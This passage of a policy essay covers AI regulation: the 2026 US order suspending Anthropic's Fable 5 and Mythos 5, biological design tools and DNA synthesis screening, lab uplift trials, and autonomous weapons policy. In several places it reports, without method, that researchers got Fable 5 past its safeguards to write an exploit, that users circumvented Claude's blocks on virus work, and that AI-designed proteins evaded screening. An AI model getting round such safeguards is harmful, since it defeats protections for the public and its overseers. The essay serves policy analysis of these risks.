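Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* summarises press reports that Amazon took its concerns to senior officials on 11 June, and that the officials spent nearly 24 hours urging Anthropic to withdraw the model. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5 e Fable 5* reports that David Sacks, a former Trump adviser, said the government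 had asked Anthropic to fix the problem and the company had done nothing. But a source familiar with Anthropic's position said the company had 90 minutes to remove the model and no earlier warning of a national security threat.

On the evening of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued an order requiring a licence before any foreign national could have access to either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models.

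Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both accounts can be true, because he named a risk recognised in export law but apparently presented no evidence for it. Officials reportedly also suspected that a group linked to China had already used Amazon's method. Anthropic disputed this and said the White House had never raised it with them.

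In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known flaws. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company's position.

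In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick which technical tests the order was based on, whether other public models had the same ability, and whether his department had held them all to the same standard. They also asked what would persuade him to lift the order. A developer would need all these answers to know whether its next model was at risk of a similar order.

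On 26 June the department allowed listed organisations to use Mythos 5, after Lutnick decided that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Frenkel and Swanson report in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity and work with it on standards for future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

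By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. Anthropic had also tried the same tasks on other models, and several weaker ones, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year. Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but if they are right, the added harm in the expected-harm formula would be close to zero, because the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards gave attackers almost nothing they did not already have.

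The case supports the sceptic in one respect. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared an underlying model, so a limit on training compute could not have restricted one without the other. They differed in their safeguards and in who could use them, and the government could act on both. It let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again while Fable 5 was still unavailable, then accepted a new safeguard as part of the solution for Fable 5. The order also took effect within hours, three days after release, whereas a compute cap works only before a model is trained.

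The government did not follow the steps of a good evaluation, however, or at least it never published them. It announced no threshold in advance and no comparison with other models. Just Security noted that the government had published neither the order nor its reason for issuing it. Earlier in 2026 the government had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist in a dispute over military use of its models, so observers had some reason to wonder whether it would have treated another company the same way. A fixed compute threshold is a cruder test, but everyone can see whether it is applied equally to all companies.

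The legal basis was also uncertain. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026), by lawyers at Mayer Brown, points out that the department had advised three times since 2009 that remote use of software is not an export. A bill to give the department power over remote access was still before Congress. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

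Other developers were also affected. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. According to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Sam Altman said extensive safety testing was a reasonable idea but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". Axios reports that the shutdown also took the models away from allied countries that had been using them for cyber defence.

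The order worked so quickly only because both models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. A similar order could not have recalled an open-weight model.

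## Biological design tools and what can be monitored

Many of the specialised AI tools that biologists use can no longer be recalled, because their developers have published them for anyone to download. These tools also need far less training compute than a frontier chatbot, so even the largest fall below the general size thresholds now in law. In biology, it is better to monitor specific abilities than size. Tests for the abilities that matter are still immature, though, and the most practical check at present is to screen orders for synthetic DNA, whatever software produced the design.

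### Chatbots and design tools

A chatbot works with text and can explain a published paper, help plan an experiment or suggest why one failed. A biological design tool learns from biological data, such as DNA sequences or protein structures, and makes predictions about molecules or generates new sequences. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), reports that one such tool, ESM3, designed a working fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one.

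A chatbot might let more people attempt work that now takes years of training. A biological design tool is little use to someone without a laboratory, but it might let skilled people make something that does not exist in nature. Zakaria (2026) calls design tools a different "threat surface" from language models in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks chatbots have so far changed the risk fairly little and worries more about models built for biology, according to enikos.gr's summary of a *New York Times* analysis. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London expects the nearer danger to come from organisations that already have laboratories and experts, because AI would amplify their abilities (Digi24, *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*).

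The distinction between general-purpose models and biological design tools is becoming less clear. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, examines general-purpose agents that can plan a task and operate biological tools themselves. Claude has already designed proteins that bind to chosen targets, and laboratory tests confirmed the designs. OpenAI and the company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, where it tried more than 36,000 reaction mixtures and cut the cost of a standard protein from $698 to $422 a gram. *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, in Hindustan Times, notes that people still had to keep the laboratory running. An agent with a small design tool may be able to do things that neither could do alone, and adding up each model's training compute would not reveal this.

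### The separate limit of 10^23 FLOP

President Biden's 2023 executive order set its general reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP but used 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order did not explain the lower figure. The likely reason is that a sequence model uses all of its training compute on biology and can become very good at a narrow task with much less compute than a chatbot, which uses most of its own on language, code and general knowledge. At least one biological model, the Chinese protein model xTrimoPGLM, had already passed 10^23, but none was close to 10^26.

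| Model | Year | Main training data | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM | 2023 | Proteins | 6 × 10^23 |
| Evo 1 | 2024 | DNA of microbes and their viruses | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| ESM3, largest version | 2024 | Proteins | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Evo 2, largest version | 2025 | DNA from all domains of life | 2.2 × 10^24 |
| EDEN, largest version | 2026 | DNA collected from the environment | 1.6 × 10^24 |
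| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | General text | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | General text and other data | 5 × 10^26 |

ESM3's developers published its training compute, and Epoch AI estimated Grok 4's. The other figures come from the usual formula, 6 × parameters × training tokens. Evo 2, for example, has 40 billion parameters and trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA, each counted as one token, so its total is 6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9 × 10^12), or about 2.2 × 10^24 operations.

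Evo 2 used about 22 times as much compute as the biological threshold, but Grok 4 used more than 200 times as much as Evo 2. The EU's general threshold of 10^25 FLOP would not cover any of the biological models in the table. MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, chosen with superintelligence in mind, would have forbidden the largest versions of ESM3, Evo 2 and EDEN but allowed Evo 1.

The wording of the biological threshold also left a gap. If a developer had trained a general model with 10^25 FLOP and devoted a tenth of the run to DNA, it would have spent 10^24 FLOP on biology, ten times the threshold. The threshold still would not have applied, because the model would not have been trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but any replacement order would have to deal with this gap.

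A bigger problem is that size is a weak guide to what a biological model can do. ProteinGym, a widely used set of tests, measures how well models predict the effects of mutations. Pascal Notin, who helped create it, reported in 2025 that protein language models stopped improving on it somewhere between one and four billion parameters, and that some larger ones did worse. Smaller models that also used protein structures or comparisons between related proteins often beat them. ProteinGym tests prediction rather than design, so larger models could still be better at design. Still, the results suggest that a regulator who ranked biological models by compute would often get the order wrong.

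Chan and colleagues describe how researchers repurposed a drug-discovery model within hours to generate tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, a case in which the model's objective mattered far more than its size.

### AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria

In September 2025, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory in California, reported that they had used the AI models Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design the complete genomes of working viruses. The viruses were bacteriophages, or phages, which infect bacteria and may be useful against antibiotic-resistant infections. The researchers used a small, well-studied phage as their template and tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, of which 16 worked. *Science* published the study in August 2026.

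Training Evo 1 took only about an eighth of the compute set by the 2023 order's biological threshold. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* says more generally that a relatively lightweight model can be enough if it is further trained on the right biological data. A threshold low enough to cover Evo 1 would have to be near 10^22 FLOP, which 30 H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed could perform in about 10 days. Many university groups could manage that.

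The study falls far short of designing a human pathogen. The template's genome has only about 5,400 letters, compared with millions for a typical bacterium. Chan and colleagues know of no published work in which a laboratory confirmed a new human pathogen designed by AI. They cite later research showing that the working phages were evolutionarily close to known ones, and other work showing that Evo 2's longer sequences lack much of the organisation of natural genomes.

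They also distinguish several achievements that people tend to treat as one: predicting what a protein does, improving an existing protein, designing a new one, writing a genome, making a genome that works, and making a dangerous organism. A completely new sequence can be harmless. This scale is more useful to a regulator than compute because it describes what to look for.

### How many risky tools are open

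RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have tried to look for specific abilities across the whole field. They found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many appearing in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. They then assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of these Red, meaning high concern, and 15 Amber, meaning they should be followed up case by case.

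Eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were fully open source, and 47 of all 57 tools had at least one open component. The assessors found no correlation between how useful a tool might be for misuse and how easy it was to get, so developers were not, on the whole, controlling the riskier tools more tightly.

The index is limited evidence of danger, because a Red rating reflects what a tool could contribute, and nobody has shown that any of the 13 Red tools has helped cause harm. The 57 tools were selected as the most advanced, so the share of risky tools among all 1,107 is probably much lower. But the index shows that experts can sort biological tools by function, which measuring compute does not do.

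### Trials of novices in the laboratory

The concern with chatbots is uplift, or how much they improve what a user can do. The models perform very well on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of computer-based tasks. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

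The largest test in a physical laboratory, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), is much less dramatic. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The five tasks together resembled the work of producing a virus, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions or teacher, and the people judging the samples did not know which group had produced them.

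Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, but even that could have been due to chance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

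So few people finished that the main result is hard to interpret. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not transform what a novice could do, but weak evidence that they did not help. The AI group also got further through the work, leading at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

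Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This fits the usual explanation for the poor results, which is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge that people pick up by watching and practising. A smaller trial of ten novices at Los Alamos National Laboratory also found no significant benefit.

A reanalysis published in November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans), complicates that explanation. It examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. For one task, the original study had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, of whom 12 (21%) succeeded. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials with the right method, so the success rate for the hands-on part could have been as high as 41%. Many of the others had failed earlier, at a step that required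 no manual skill and on which the models often gave wrong advice. The reanalysis also found that models from 2026 no longer made several of those mistakes and handled badly worded questions better.

They expect a new trial to find more uplift, which seems likely, but nobody has published one. The people who chose the wrong materials might have failed in the lab anyway. Novices may also be the wrong group to study. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology could gain more, because they can ask precise questions and recognise a bad answer.

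Trials like this measure risk far more directly than a compute total does, but they are slow. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session, and better models had come out by then. If a regulator waited for a laboratory trial of each model before deciding about it, the model would always be out of date by the time of the decision.

### Checking the model

Developers are in the best position to check a biological model, since they can test it before release and decide whether to publish it. Many are university groups without a safety team, but outsiders can help, as RAND and its partner did. RAND now plans to turn the index into an observatory that tracks new tools continuously. It would offer a public summary, detailed assessments for governments, and a calculator developers can use to rate their own work.

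Checks of this kind can catch a small tool with a worrying function, which a size threshold would miss. They don't detect when someone later trains a published tool further or combines it with others. They are also voluntary almost everywhere.

Biological design tools are harder to make safe than chatbots. Developers teach chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but a sequence model takes in one sequence and returns another, with no stated purpose to show whether the request is dangerous. Chan and colleagues conclude that safety techniques developed for general-purpose models transfer poorly to biological ones. Design tools are also harder to test, because an expert can mark a chatbot's written answer, but the only sure way to learn whether a designed sequence works is to make it, and nobody should make a dangerous one. Evaluators have to rely on harmless substitutes and predictions from other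 software.

### Controlling the training data

A developer can also limit what a model learns. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses known to infect humans so that the model would be poor at working with them. This takes little effort, needs no monitoring and works against anyone who downloads the model and uses it as released.

Excluding data from a model's training does not stop somebody who is willing to train the model further. Chan and colleagues describe a later study in which researchers trained Evo 2 on some of the excluded kind of data and recovered a modest part of the missing ability. This took expertise, but much of the relevant data is public, and fine-tuning needs only a small fraction of the compute used in the original training.

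Some researchers therefore want to control the data itself. In early 2026, a group that included Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University proposed "biosecurity data levels", modeled on laboratory biosafety levels. Nearly all biological data would stay open. Restrictions would tighten for the small share that could most help a model learn what makes a pathogen dangerous, and at the top levels researchers would have to prove their identity and work on secure computers.

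Database keepers, and the funders who set their rules, would carry out most of this plan. It would be most effective for data not yet collected, since copies of existing data are already all over the world. It also has an advantage over compute controls, because new measurements of this kind come from a limited number of specialised laboratories. The plan would burden people who study the same pathogens to make vaccines. The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reports that the British government is considering the related question of how far to intervene in partnerships between AI companies and research institutions that hold large collections of genomes.

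### Watching the users

A company that runs a model on its own servers can see what people ask it. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which researchers in unnamed countries had tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins. Some had got around the restrictions after Claude blocked their first requests, which was one reason the company became suspicious. Several of the requests seem to have come from state laboratories.

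These users need AI least and could do the most with it, and other checks barely constrain them, because a state laboratory can train its own models and make its own DNA. Monitoring still detected them, which is notable, but Anthropic could not easily tell whether they were doing anything wrong. Legitimate laboratories run very similar experiments to prepare for pandemics and develop vaccines, and a list of questions does not show what someone intends.

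Managed access is meant to screen users before they start work. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has published a framework for biological AI tools in which the developer rates each tool's risk, offers different levels of access, and checks that users have a legitimate reason for the level they want. A university could give everyone a tool's harmless functions and reserve the rest for known researchers. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will work on something similar with Google DeepMind, which intends to give trusted users its frontier and specialised science models. The lab has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

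Neither monitoring nor managed access can cover the eight Red tools that were fully open, though their developers could stop publishing new versions.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A digital design can't infect anyone until somebody turns it into a physical molecule, which most laboratories do by ordering DNA from a specialised supplier. The supplier can compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

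This check works the same way whether the design came from Evo 2, a chatbot, an open-weight model or a person with a textbook. It needs no estimate of anyone's training compute. It also takes place when the attacker has to deal with a business and leave a record.

The main technical weakness of screening is that it looks for resemblance to known sequences, and AI can produce sequences that do the same job without looking much like them. A study in *Science* in October 2025 found that some AI-redesigned proteins passed the screening software that suppliers use. The researchers worked only on computers and did not show that the designs would be harmful, and the software companies released fixes before the paper appeared. It is reassuring that people can repair screening this quickly, but somebody has to keep looking for new gaps.

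Screening also depends on which suppliers take part. In *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who heads a company that makes DNA and screens its orders, argues that the law should require all DNA suppliers to screen, because one that doesn't saves money and may win the sale. Benchtop synthesisers are another gap because they make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, where no supplier sees the sequences. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that biologists can also alter organisms in many ways without ordering new DNA.

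### Screening rules in the United States, Britain and the EU

For decades, DNA screening in the United States was voluntary. A 2024 framework under the Biden administration tied it to federal research money, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered his officials to revise or replace that framework within 90 days. The White House issued the new policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes it.

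Anyone who receives federal money for the life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA) and keep records for at least eight years. The first stage of the 2024 framework set the minimum at 200 nucleotides. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and test the screening software by trying to evade it. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

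The policy takes full effect in October 2027. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much so quickly. The rules do not cover benchtop machines already in use, though manufacturers may voluntarily offer to buy them back or exchange them.

The largest gap is that private buyers are exempt. Trump's 2025 order had aimed to cover research without federal funding too. Such research makes up an estimated 25% of the work on human pathogens in the United States, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. The new policy only encourages suppliers to screen everyone. Many probably will, since treating all customers alike is simpler, but a supplier with no federally funded customers has little reason to.

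Closing that gap would take an act of Congress. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would close it, and the idea has unusually broad support. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American companies that make DNA in signing an open letter asking for mandatory screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). The DNA makers' support is more persuasive, because the duty would fall on their industry, while the AI companies have an interest in placing it there.

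Britain has had guidance on nucleic acid screening since October 2024. It is broader than the American policy in that it addresses all users and suppliers, whoever pays for the research. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* explains that suppliers should verify the customer's identity for every order and ask customers to update their details every 18 months. The guidance is not binding, but in August 2026 ministers were considering a law that would make screening compulsory.

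The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act includes screening, as the American campaign group ARI (2026) notes. Such an act would bind suppliers across the EU once the European Parliament and the member states had adopted it, whether or not the suppliers' customers had public funding. *Closing the implementation gap* argues for a single European framework that covers both sequences and customers. IBBIS, an international non-profit, already offers free screening software that any supplier can use.

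Screening rules are patchy elsewhere. An international technical standard has existed since 2024, but no country has to adopt it, and *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* identifies a group of countries with no explicit rules. DNA is easy to send by post, so a strict national law only partly protects a country. Countries that stay outside a compute cap weaken it in a similar way, but joining late does less harm with DNA screening, because each supplier that starts screening removes one more place to buy DNA without it.

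Gronvall supports screening but calls it one tool among many. She would put more money into vaccines and preparing hospitals, which would help in any pandemic, deliberate or not.

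## AI that controls weapons

A neural network that trained for about an hour on a gaming computer can fly a drone as well as a human champion. Limits on training compute therefore do almost nothing to restrict AI that steers weapons. Rules about what a weapon may do and who must approve an attack address the danger more directly. But they are hard to enforce because an army can change a weapon's software quickly and outsiders can rarely tell what the software did.

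### Steering, target selection and the decision to fire

In the simplest form of AI weapons control, a person chooses the target and software steers the weapon to it. Ukraine relied partly on such software in June 2025, when its small drones attacked airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, operators picked the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could correct their course after losing the radio link and detonate on their own. These abilities matter in war because jamming often cuts a drone off from its pilot.

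Software can also choose which vehicle, building or person to attack. It may do this aboard the weapon or at a headquarters, where it gives officers a list of targets. Press investigations found that the Israeli army used two such headquarters systems, Lavender and The Gospel, to identify suspected targets in Gaza. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) points out that these systems support human decisions and are not themselves autonomous weapons. But officers may get used to approving whatever the software suggests, which would make their approval a weak check on its choices.

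Finally, AI can advise on whether to attack, or take part in that decision, without being connected to a weapon. The company Scale AI describes "agentic warfare", in which AI agents analyse incoming data and propose courses of action to commanders. The most extreme decision of this kind is whether to launch nuclear weapons.

### The training compute of a racing drone

Drone racing gives a rare public measure of how much compute precise flight requires. Human pilots wear headsets that show the view from the drone's camera and steer it through a course of gates at more than 100 kilometres an hour. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) described Swift, a drone that flew such a course using only its onboard sensors and computer. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and set the fastest time.

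One small network in Swift finds the gates in the camera image. A conventional program combines the result with motion-sensor data to estimate the drone's position, and a second network turns that estimate into flight commands. The team trained this second network by reinforcement learning in a simulator, rewarding progress towards the next gate and penalising crashes. They then recorded about 50 seconds of real flight, adjusted the simulator to match, and trained the network a little more.

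The main training covered 100 million simulated steps and took 50 minutes on a workstation with one Nvidia RTX 3090, a graphics card made mainly for gaming. The card's peak speed in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about 3.6 × 10^13 operations per second, which gives an upper bound:

3,000 seconds × 3.6 × 10^13 ≈ 1.1 × 10^17 FLOP

The extra training used a fifth as many steps and raises the bound to about 1.3 × 10^17.

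| Limit or threshold | FLOP | Multiple of Swift's upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Approval level in MIRI's draft treaty | 10^22 | 77,000 |
| Biological threshold in Biden's 2023 order | 10^23 | 770,000 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | 77 million |
| General threshold in Biden's 2023 order | 10^26 | 770 million |

The real figure is probably much lower. The flight network has only about 21,000 parameters, so at the usual estimate of six operations per parameter, one pass through the 100 million steps takes about 1.3 × 10^13 FLOP. Even with repeated passes and a helper network used only in training, the total would probably stay below 10^15. These figures exclude the gate-finding network, but it was small enough to run on the drone. A rule that covered Swift would have to apply to an hour of training on a gaming computer.

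A racecourse is much easier than a battlefield. Swift had a map of the gates, and nobody tried to jam it, hide the gates or shoot it down. Eight of its ten defeats came from collisions, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that it could fail if the surroundings looked different from those in training.

Later systems have needed less help. In April 2025 an autonomous drone with a single cheap camera won a competition in Abu Dhabi, the first champion-level victory at an event organised by outsiders, according to *SkyDreamer* (2025). The winning team described its system in *MonoRace* (2026). The drone in *On Your Own* (2025) outperformed professional pilots in an arena with equipment for measuring its exact position. It was also competitive with a champion in an arena without that equipment, where the team could not use such measurements to tune its software.

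### Autonomy in current wars

Selecting targets can take even less computing than flying a race. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and attack enemy radars on its own in the early 1990s, long before anyone trained a large language model. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that some autonomous weapons use no AI at all. Telling a soldier from a civilian is much harder than finding a radar, but a weapon that does it poorly can still be dangerous.

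Reports from recent wars suggest that some weapons now use onboard AI to find and attack targets. Russia deployed the V2U drone in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence says it can find, choose and attack targets without any link to an operator, though this account deserves some caution because Ukraine is at war with Russia. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacking convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without a data connection. Some analysts concluded that the drones had been fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes. There is strong evidence that software guides weapons to chosen targets, but the evidence that it also chooses them is more contested.

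Training compute is more relevant to AI that advises commanders. A system that reads intelligence reports and compares plans of attack may well use a frontier model, which a compute threshold could cover. But the threshold would apply equally whether the model was used to propose targets or tutor students, because it doesn't account for what an armed force connects the model to or how much authority the model is given.

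### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Defense Department has had a policy on autonomous weapons based on function and authority since 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further operator input. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Neither definition depends on training compute.

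Both kinds of weapon must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and again before troops use them. Developers must test them against a realistic enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. A weapon that cannot complete its attack within the intended time and area must stop or ask for instructions. If the algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially from what the officials approved, the review starts again.

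The directive still gives the military a lot of discretion. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 revision, stressed that the policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop" (a person who approves each attack), and this is still true of the 2023 text. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, as are supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, and the directive does not cover cyber weapons.

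Nobody has defined "appropriate" either. The United States told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgement depends on the situation. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent to destroy a particular formation of tanks. If the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives, it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. Britain instead requires "appropriate human oversight", while 42 states told the UN's expert group in 2025 that they wanted "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

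### How closely the Pentagon follows its own rules

The Pentagon also has a 2021 memo on responsible AI that encourages continued monitoring of AI projects. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials responsible for ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements did not match the memo's principles. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their project after deployment. The office that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten posts. The sample was small and some projects were at an early stage, but the findings suggest that the Pentagon itself may not know how its systems behave in use.

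Policy is meanwhile moving towards more autonomy. In June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), ordering the Pentagon to adopt AI faster and to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the dangers of a rapid rewrite, especially one that shortened testing or made it harder for commanders to exercise judgement.

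In April, the military had already revised its doctrine on choosing targets without announcing it. The new text describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, and warns that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That can be true because the doctrine concerns the future, but the doctrine makes the current practice look temporary.

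Congress may put some of the rules into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June as part of the annual defence bill. It would require that operators can supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and that the military keeps records of how each system selected its targets. The Pentagon would also have to track failures and near misses. The testing office responsible for much of this work faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, and the House version of the bill left more to the Pentagon.

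### Nuclear decisions

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first such joint statement by American and Chinese leaders. The statement is short and not legally binding, and it gives neither country a way to verify that the other complies. Still, each government has a strong reason to comply, because a mistaken launch could destroy the country that launched.

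The Senate committee's draft goes further for the United States, by prohibiting AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not prohibit AI from choosing nuclear targets, a prohibition Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in a separate bill. Neither a ban on AI decisions nor the Lima statement specifies how much a leader may rely on AI advice. Suppose a warning system reports incoming missiles, an AI system judges the report to be genuine, and the president has ten minutes to respond. The president would formally make the decision, but might have no time to question the AI's judgement. A rule that covered this case would have to set out what information the president receives, how AI produced it and what independent evidence is required.

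### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on possible elements of an international instrument. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called on governments to use these elements as the basis for a binding treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Human Rights Watch and its partners define these weapons by function, as ones that select and engage targets based on sensor data rather than human input.

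The convention's 128 parties met in Geneva from 16 November until after four in the morning on the 21st. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Decisions require consensus, so any country can block one. Ukraine, which uses drones as heavily as any country, was among those willing to accept a binding protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

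The parties agreed to develop an instrument over the next two years but left open whether it would be legally binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and to restrict the others. It also pointed to an October resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations.

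A treaty would not directly control everyone who could build such weapons. Before the conference, the UN human rights office warned that autonomous weapons that target people could become increasingly available to armed groups and criminals. Swift makes that warning more plausible because it took little computing power to train and flew an 870-gram drone built mostly from commercial parts.

### Anthropic's restrictions on military use

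A company that supplies a general-purpose model can set its own limits through the contract and through training, and Anthropic tried both. It held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and in September it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's account, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company dropped every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The two sides could not agree on these. In March 2026 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon ordered the company's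 products removed from military systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

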